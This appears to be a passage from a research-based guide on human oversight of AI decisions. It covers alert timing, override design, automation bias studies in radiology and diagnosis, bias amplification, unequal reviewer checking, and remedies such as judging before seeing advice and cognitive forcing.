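An alert has to leave enough time for the person to notice it, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose a drone operator needs 4 seconds to notice a collision warning, 6 to understand it and 3 to choose a manoeuvre, and the drone needs 7 seconds to turn away. The warning must come at least 20 seconds before the collision. If the drone and another aircraft are approaching each other at 60 metres per second, it must come when they are at least 1.2 kilometres apart.

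If those figures are averages, roughly half of all takeovers will come too late. The designer should allow enough time for nearly everyone to finish, and measure that time while operators are busy with their usual work. NASA notes that warning pilots earlier, by widening the warning threshold, can make them more likely to keep a safe distance but also leads to more manoeuvres that turn out to be unnecessary. If no threshold gives people enough time without causing too many false alarms, the system needs a safe automatic response, such as making the drone hover.

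### Overriding and placement

Rejecting advice should take no more effort than accepting it. Suppose a nurse can accept a recommendation with one click but has to open a menu and type a reason to reject it, which takes 30 seconds longer. A nurse who doubts 20 recommendations in a shift would spend an extra ten minutes rejecting them, and may start to accept some instead. The accept and reject buttons should be the same size and equally easy to reach. If the hospital needs reasons, it can offer a short list or ask for them after the urgent work.

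People also need ways to correct part of a plan. In Chen and colleagues' model, a transparent system lets operators change its assumptions and compare alternatives. For example, a clerk might tell the appointment agent to ignore travel distance because a relative will drive the patient. If the clerk can only accept or reject the whole plan, rejecting it means redoing the parts the agent got right.

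Control over when to use automation may also affect whether people keep using it. In a simulator study by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL), aviators' continued reliance on automation was more strongly linked to delegating tasks to it (0.31) than to complying with it (0.19). The researchers recommend designs that leave the choice to the operator and prompt them when their workload changes, though the study doesn't prove that more control causes better reliance.

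Important information should appear where people are already looking. A radiologist can read a confidence rating beside a mark on the image at a glance, but would have to look away to find it on a second screen. Two experiments in the 2018 review fit this advice. More transparency did not slow people down when some of the agent's reasoning appeared on the map itself, but it did in the second experiment, where the information appeared in a separate area below the map. The experiments also compared different levels of transparency, so placement may not be the only cause.

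If an operator is looking elsewhere, a sound or vibration may work better than another message on the screen. Emergency controls should be within reach from the normal working position, usable with gloves if the job requires them, and hard to press by accident.

### A failed display and its partial repair

Showing people everything an AI agent does can make its work harder to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for its user. Users could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that were hard to undo. The display listed every step, with summaries and screenshots.

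Twelve employees of a large technology company tried it on three tasks. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, errors occurred in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to compare ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the basket but the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. Many participants found the display long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

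The researchers then tried three shorter displays with another twelve people. Participants found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements, fewer with a display built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when one step fails.

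The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. For the aquarium tickets in the price comparison, it could list the children's ages and the number of visits beside the prices the agent had used. In a test with twelve participants, people found errors faster than with the original display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely improved (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These estimates are imprecise because the test had so few participants.

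Users of other agents ask for similar improvements. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed wanted to see more of what their agents were doing. Participants asked for a record of past actions and more precise ways to limit future ones. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) recommends starting with an overview, letting people trace each step, and interrupting them only when their involvement is worth it.

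A record of actions still leaves out what the agent failed to do. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled through the appetisers section, although its heading was visible on the page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that displays should also help people review sources the agent did not open and information it looked for but could not find.

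## Detecting bias in joint decisions

A bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as a tendency to miss cancers that the AI has not marked. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel out over many cases, biased errors add up. The bias in a joint decision can come from how people use advice, from the AI's output, or from both together. Overall accuracy doesn't show which of these is responsible, so an evaluator has to test for each.

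### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked her scan. They make an omission error when they miss a problem the system did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people made both kinds of mistake with older automation in settings such as aviation.

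When an AI misses a problem, the lack of a warning can reassure people, whereas wrong advice at least gives them something to check. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, argues that this danger grows as clinicians come to trust a system. They have some reason to feel reassured. If 1% of scans show cancer, and an AI marks 90% of those and 5% of the healthy ones, only about 0.1% of unmarked scans show cancer. But a radiologist who therefore looks less carefully at unmarked scans will find fewer of the cancers the AI missed.

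To test for automation bias, an evaluator can plant wrong advice in cases with known answers. Some people see each case with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. To test for omission errors, the evaluator can have the AI give no warning of a real problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count is too high if some residents would have made the same mistake alone. If 35% of people give the planted wrong answer with the advice and 10% give it without, the advice accounts for 25 percentage points.

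*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

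| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger still. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled.

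In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The readers also looked at fewer points per second on these images when using the AI.

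By contrast, readers did better with AI on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. The share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Everyone read without AI first, so practice may explain some of that improvement, but it can't easily explain why they found fewer cancers. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) notes that the readers had little experience with AI and that the study tested only one company's product.

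The harm in practice depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose it misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers. At the rates in the experiment, readers would find 71 of those 100 without the AI and 39 with it, or 32 fewer. The AI could still be worth using if it helped readers find more than 32 extra cancers among the other 900.

### What experience protects against

The earlier study *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

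| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped most when the AI made a case look more serious than it was. Inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of how strongly such suggestions swayed people, while very experienced ones averaged 1.2. A later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%.

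Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when Dratsch and colleagues' system misled them. Experience also seems to offer little protection against omissions, since the readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' experience. An organisation should therefore include its senior staff in the test, and plant cases where the system misses a problem as well as cases where it raises a false alarm.

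The exact percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, and nobody read the images without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they use a real product.

### Seeing the advice first

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgement to shift towards the first answer they see. A radiologist who sees "probably benign" before looking at a scan may search for signs that support that reading. Someone who forms an opinion before seeing the advice can compare the two, but may then cling to their own opinion.

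To measure anchoring, an evaluator can vary both the AI's advice and when people see it. Suppose valuers estimate the price of a house, and the AI's estimate is £180,000 for half of them and £240,000 for the rest. Among valuers who see the advice first, the final estimates average £195,000 and £225,000. This £30,000 difference is half the £60,000 difference in the advice. Among valuers who commit to a figure before seeing the advice, the average final estimates differ by only £12,000, a fifth of the difference in the advice. The effect of timing is the difference between these two fractions.

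A stronger pull toward the AI's estimate is harmful only if it makes the valuers' estimates less accurate. If the AI is much more accurate than the valuers, those who see its estimate first may do better. The evaluator therefore also needs to compare each group's estimates with the actual sale price.

There is limited direct evidence on how the timing of an AI's output affects people's decisions. In the experiment on predicting re-arrests, answering before seeing the AI's prediction had mixed effects. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged each case before seeing the AI's output. Some then changed only their confidence, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A test that records only final answers would not detect these changes in confidence.

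Practising alone before using an AI is different from judging each case before seeing its advice, and may not help people avoid its errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI was right about most images but always wrong about one type. People who worked alone first misclassified 7% of the images of that type, then 37% once they had the AI, the same rate as people who used the AI from the start.

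### The same advice under two labels

People may reject an AI's advice because it is bad or because it comes from an AI. An evaluator can separate these reasons by giving everyone identical advice and telling half of them that it comes from a person. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used this method in a task where people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Participants then saw another answer and could change their own. The table shows how often they changed their answer when the two differed.

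| Real source of the answer | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Another person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The AI label at least roughly doubled the rate at which people switched, regardless of the answer's actual source. Researchers often call this algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion. The difference in accuracy was too small to justify such a large effect, since the AI was right about 66% of the time, compared with about 63% for the people whose answers it had learned from.

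Other experiments have found aversion to AI. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an influential 2015 paper that found people less forgiving of an AI's errors than of a human's. An evaluator can test for this by attributing the same mistake to an AI and to a human, then measuring how much less often people follow each source afterwards.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, helps explain the conflicting results on whether people prefer AI or humans. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to an individual (by 0.27 standard deviations). When either condition was missing, they preferred humans (by 0.50 standard deviations). Hospital staff might therefore welcome an AI that measures tumours but resist one that recommends how to care for a dying patient.

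The preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour, so an organisation should not rely on a survey. A preference for human advice is a bias only when people reject the AI despite having good evidence that its advice is better.

### Bias in the AI's output

An AI can learn a bias from the decisions or data used to train it, and it may exaggerate that bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people called 53% of the sets of faces "more sad", although the correct share was 50%. An image classifier trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

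The classifier's bias depended on how much random error the training answers contained. When the researchers trained it on almost entirely correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it also leaned 3 points towards "sad". When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it called every set sad. If the answers contain no useful information about the faces, the classifier can do no better than always giving the slightly more common answer.

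To detect such a bias, the evaluator runs the AI alone on cases with known answers and compares its misses and false alarms across groups. The known answers should not come from the kind of human decisions the AI learned from. The classifier agreed with 69% of such decisions but was right 66% of the time, so using them as the standard would have overstated its accuracy.

Where no answer is clearly right, as when an AI ranks job applicants, the evaluator can test for bias by submitting the same CV twice with only the name changed. The same method can reveal less obvious preferences. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that language models prefer text written by language models, so a CV could gain an advantage because the applicant used one to write it.

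### When people take on the AI's bias

People can learn an AI's bias and apply it to cases before they see its advice. Glickman and Sharot had 50 new participants judge sets of faces alone and then with the biased classifier. On each trial with the AI, participants answered before seeing its response. Alone, after a little practice, they called 49.9% of the sets "more sad". With the AI, they did so 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no significant change.

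This affects the two-step protocol for measuring reliance. Once someone has worked with an AI for a while, their first answer may no longer show what they would have thought without it, so the evaluator needs a baseline from before that person started using the AI.

Asking people whether the AI has influenced them is not enough to detect bias. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what share of a group of dots moved right. An accurate algorithm improved their own estimates, and a biased one distorted them by a similar amount. Yet people reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

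The effect extends to social judgements. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. In hiring experiments described in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, people working with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly. If a company trains its next model on such hiring decisions, the bias can feed back into the AI.

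To test whether the bias remains without the AI, an evaluator can switch the AI off and compare its former users with people who never had it. Vicente and Matute (2026) did this with their tissue task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The table shows errors on the type of image that the AI always got wrong.

| | While one group used the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI, with no warning about errors | 35% | 24% |
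| Never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

Many people made these errors even though they knew the AI was fallible. About 81% of those who had used it without a warning said they had noticed mistakes in its advice. Former users also tended to follow the AI's bias on ambiguous images it had never classified for them, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells.

The whole task took about 13 minutes, so the experiment shows that the bias outlasts the advice but not that it lasts for weeks. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts. A workplace trial could measure this by testing staff without the AI on the same day and again a month later.

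A human bias and a different bias in the AI can also reinforce each other. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. In their experiment, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The second version made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the AI, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. Someone who forgets that dengue is rare has less reason to question an AI that diagnoses it too often.

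A test of how human and AI bias combine should include both a biased and an unbiased version of the AI, and measure people's own bias before they use either. If the biased version distorts decisions most among people who already share its bias, testing the AI and the people separately will underestimate the bias in their joint decisions.

### Unequal checking

Human review can make an AI's error rates relatively less equal across groups even when it reduces errors for every group. If an AI misses 10% of true cases in group A and 20% in group B, and reviewers catch half of the misses in A but only a quarter of those in B, the miss rates fall to 5% and 15%. Group B's miss rate was twice group A's before review and is three times as high afterward.

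| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the AI | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Caught by reviewers | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by the team | 50 (5%) | 150 (15%) |

The AI was twice as likely to miss a case in group B as in group A, and the team was three times as likely. Neither the number of missed cases that reviewers caught (50 in each group) nor the absolute difference in miss rates (10 percentage points both before and after review) shows this increase in relative disparity. Evaluators should report each group's miss rates and the share of the AI's misses that reviewers catch, and do the same for false alarms.

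Reviewers may catch fewer of the AI's misses in group B because they are prejudiced or because those misses are harder to spot. To tell which, the evaluator can show different reviewers the same case and AI advice but change the person's stated group. If reviewers correct the AI less often when the stated group is B, the label is affecting their decisions.

This kind of selective following occurs in some real court decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges who received algorithmic advice on sentencing. Race predicted when the judges departed from the advice, and their departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a similar result for pretrial detention, where judges' discretion increased racial disparities.

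It also cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. If an AI is least accurate for group B, this behaviour would produce the pattern in the example even if the reviewers were not prejudiced.

In lending, evidence cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that most human overrides are either no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. A small number of lenders improved on the model in both accuracy and fairness, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them beforehand.

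Human review can also reduce disparities. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared decisions by staff using an algorithm against an estimate of what the algorithm would have decided alone. Staff decisions led to smaller differences in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, gender and social class. The algorithm's extra investigations of the affected groups were not associated with a greater reduction in harm, so reducing the disparities does not seem to have harmed children. *Man and machine* also cites a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, although it reported a shortage of good studies.

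These results don't justify assuming that reviewers will either correct an AI's bias or make it worse, so an organisation has to check its own decisions. This is difficult when the decision determines which outcomes the organisation sees. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Small samples also make bias hard to detect. With only 100 true cases in each group, reviewers in the example would catch 5 of the AI's 10 misses in group A and 5 of its 20 in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

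## Reducing bias in joint decisions

An organisation that has found a bias can change when people see the advice, how they think about it, who else gives advice, what staff gain from checking, or the AI itself. Any of these remedies can lose right answers as well as prevent wrong ones. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and people reject 40% of its wrong advice and 5% of its right advice. After a warning, they reject 60% of the wrong advice and 8% of the right advice. They avoid two more errors but lose 2.7 more right answers, so the team's accuracy falls even though over-reliance has fallen too. With this AI, the warning helps only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong advice by more than nine times as many percentage points as the rejection rate for right advice.

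People often can't tell which AI advice to override. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was right. A remedy that increased overrides of right and wrong advice by a tenth each would have lost about two right answers for each one it gained.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy for anchoring is to have people judge each case before they see the AI's advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output. The table shows their accuracy on the findings radiologists are most likely to agree on.

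| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's output immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first gained about four points when the AI was wrong and lost about two when the AI was right. These differences are small and imprecisely estimated. But the AI was right on 94% of all findings, so even a small loss on those can outweigh the gain.

The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. Confidence may be part of the reason. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that higher confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the person or the AI was right. Judging first can therefore reduce over-reliance on the AI but lead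 people to rely too much on their own judgment.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 physicians and found that judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis did not improve diagnosis compared with seeing the analysis first. Physicians scored 75% on written cases with their usual resources, 82% when they judged first, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher than those who judged first. The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians had good reason to be influenced by it.

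The trial also found signs that the AI was anchoring on the physicians. When physicians went first, the AI received their answers before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had gone first. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The software should make the AI finish its own analysis before it receives the physician's.

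Having people judge before they see the AI's suggestion is most useful when they are about as accurate as the AI, or when following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one. It also requires people to do the whole task themselves, so an organisation that bought the AI to save time may lose most of that saving.

### Forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing makes people think at the moment they decide, instead of quickly accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea from medicine to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence rating. Others had to ask for the suggestion,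 wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer before seeing it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people working without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions, and the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which would have cancelled most of the gain.

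Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less, so a satisfaction survey could lead an organisation to remove a design that works. The benefit also depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. Forcing helped people both high and low in this trait spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those high in it got significantly better at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

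Newer experiments have had weaker results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some with planted errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another considered what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. People who looked for assumptions over-relied less than those who asked "what if", but neither group differed significantly from people with no forcing function. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with lower accuracy than having no forcing function. The experiment therefore gives little support to either design. Participants rated the combination as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce their errors.

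*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that reflective questions made people think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

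Using forcing on every decision also takes a lot of time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would take 50 minutes of a radiologist's day, and people may spend the wait looking at something else. If the system asks for a reason, people can paste in the same sentence each time. It makes more sense to save forcing for the few decisions where an error would do serious harm.

### Second opinions and dissent

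A second opinion can alert someone to an AI's mistake, but it can also make them doubt the AI when it is right. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a colleague who makes independent errors is right in 70. They will disagree in about 40 cases, and the AI will be right in 22 or 23 of those. Someone who treats every disagreement as a sign that the AI is wrong will be misled more often than helped.

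Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that always showing people a second opinion alongside an AI's advice reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right on 15 of 20. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion also made decisions slower. In the second, with 516, it made little difference whether the opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

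In a third experiment, people could request the second opinion. Those who did over-relied on the AI less, without rejecting more of its correct advice, but only when the second adviser agreed with the AI fairly often. This result is less certain because people chose whether to ask. Still, giving a second opinion only on request takes fewer resources than giving one on every case, and people may ask for it when they have reason to doubt the AI.

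Advice from several AI models can improve people's decisions if the models make different mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one or more AI models while they predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates. Each model was 70% accurate but got different cases wrong. People advised by three models were more accurate than people advised by one, but five models gave no further benefit. Unanimous advice encouraged over-reliance, one dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement confused people.

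If the three models' errors were independent, a simple majority vote would be right 78% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which averaging or voting usually did better than people choosing among several opinions themselves. Before showing staff a panel of advisers, an organisation should test whether the majority answer alone works as well.

An AI can also play devil's advocate. People assigned this role often argue weakly for a position they don't believe. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that Chiang and others had a language model play devil's advocate in group discussions about risk predictions, and that this improved decisions under the right conditions. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) warns that such agents often speak too late or interrupt the discussion.

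*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested an AI that argued against its own advice only when people trusted it a lot. In the experiments, lay people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. If their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Giving counterarguments when trust was high and supporting arguments when it was low reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

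This is one of the few remedies that address both errors, but it is hard to use at work. Participants rated their trust after every case, and the researchers could not accurately infer trust from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas doctors usually don't.

### Making checks worth the effort

People are more likely to check an AI's answer when checking is easy or an error would matter a lot to them. Raees and Papangelis contrast writing an email to one's boss, where a mistake could be embarrassing, with judging the tone of a tweet, where little is at stake. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

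The average value of a check is

value = chance the AI is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of the error

Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 5% of letters, a check finds 60% of the mistakes, and each one that gets through takes two hours to correct. Checking a letter then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 120 = 3.6 minutes, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. But if another department corrects the mistakes, the clerk who does the checking saves no time. The organisation can make checks quicker, for example by linking each claim to its source, or give the clerk credit for the errors they find.

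Time targets can make proper checking impossible. Suppose each case takes six minutes of work and three minutes of checking. In an eight-hour shift, one person can handle and check 53 cases. If the target is 60, there is time for only 40 checks, so even a conscientious person must skip 20. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. An organisation should therefore include checking time when it sets a caseload.

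Telling people they are responsible may not be enough to reduce bias. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians to four versions of a diagnostic task. The analysis covered 96 physicians, who diagnosed ten written cases alone and could revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-5.2.

| Responsibility | Final diagnosis right |
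|---|---|
| No statement | 59% |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 50% |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 72% |

The fall to 50% was not statistically significant, but the confidence of physicians who shared responsibility matched their accuracy significantly less well. These physicians and those who got reminders both changed their answers more often than those who saw no statement. Only the reminders improved accuracy, so the reminders probably did more than encourage physicians to change their answers.

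Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu warn that the reminders could lose their effect as people get used to them. A reminder that depends on disagreement also can't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

### Changing the AI

If the AI's own output is biased, its developer can add training cases from the group the AI serves badly, correct wrong labels, or lower the threshold for flagging members of that group, though a lower threshold causes more false alarms. In fields such as hiring and lending, the law may restrict using different thresholds for different groups.

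Correcting the AI may improve the team's decisions much less than it improves the AI's own. In the earlier example of unequal checking, the AI missed 200 of 1,000 true cases in group B and reviewers caught 50 of them, so the team missed 150. Suppose a lower threshold halves the AI's misses to 100. The remaining misses are harder to spot, and reviewers catch only 10. Reviewers have also seen many more false alarms for group B, so they dismiss 6% of the 900 correct alerts, or 54. The team now misses 90 + 54 = 144 cases, only 6 fewer than before.

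Moving a threshold also changes how people judge the cases near it. The AI in *Who Goes First?* flagged findings when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw its output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who first judged the images themselves reported 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides, so the flag probably caused much of the jump. People who used the old model may also keep its bias, as some of Vicente and Matute's participants did after the researchers switched the AI off. After correcting a model, an organisation has to measure the team's errors again as well as the AI's.

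An AI can also withhold advice on decisions where its advice would be unreliable. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people react to this in personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only some. It withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always sound, so better advice could not explain any difference between the groups.

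People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the selective AI, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own views. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less. Selective advice may therefore reduce under-reliance among confident staff, but the experiment did not test its effect on over-reliance because none of the advice was wrong. The display must also distinguish "no advice" from "no problem found", or people may take a lack of advice as reassurance.

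When several people use the same AI, they may all repeat its mistakes. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with one another more than those who made their own judgement before seeing it. In breast screening, such agreement would make the second reader a weaker check on the first. A programme could give the two readers different AI systems, or show AI output to only one of them.

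### From novices to professionals

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. In the same list, explanations based on examples or on the features the AI used had no effect, nor did displays of the AI's uncertainty. This is a reason to try forcing or a second opinion before adding another explanation, but it is not strong evidence that either will work, because the list gives the direction of each effect but not its size. The entry for forcing also includes only one study, and the entry for second opinions includes work by Lu and colleagues, who found no significant gain in accuracy.

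Nearly all the studies in that review used novices. Professionals are also prone to anchoring, as the radiologists and pathologists showed, but the remedies may not transfer to them as well. Professionals know more, so it is more valuable for them to judge before seeing the AI's advice, but they may also be more confident and reject more good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

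Professionals also repeat the task far more often. Most of these experiments gave each person between 5 and 40 cases, and a radiologist may read more than that in a morning. Even if a prompt works on the tenth case, people may be clicking through it without thinking by the thousandth. An organisation should therefore run its own trial for several weeks, compare staff with and without the remedy, and analyse the last week's results separately.

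### Choosing a first remedy

The table suggests where to start. It combines the experiments above with practical judgement, since no study has compared all these remedies.

| Bias detected | First remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice | Judge first, if people are about as accurate as the AI; otherwise, prompt them on high-risk cases | They reject more wrong advice, and the gain outweighs any right advice they lose |
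| People miss problems the AI did not flag | Search the case before seeing the AI's output | They find more planted problems that the AI misses |
| Estimates move too far towards the AI's | Write down a figure first | Final estimates are closer to the true values, not just further from the AI's |
| People reject right advice | Show supporting evidence when they disagree with the AI | RAIR rises without a large fall in RSR |
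| People stop checking when busy | Reduce the caseload or make checks quicker | They catch as many planted errors late in a busy shift as early in a quiet one |
| The AI misses more cases in one group | Correct its data or threshold | The team's misses and false alarms fall for that group, not only the AI's |
| Reviewers correct fewer errors for one group | Hide the group if it is irrelevant to the decision, or add a second reviewer | Reviewers treat identical cases alike when only the stated group changes |
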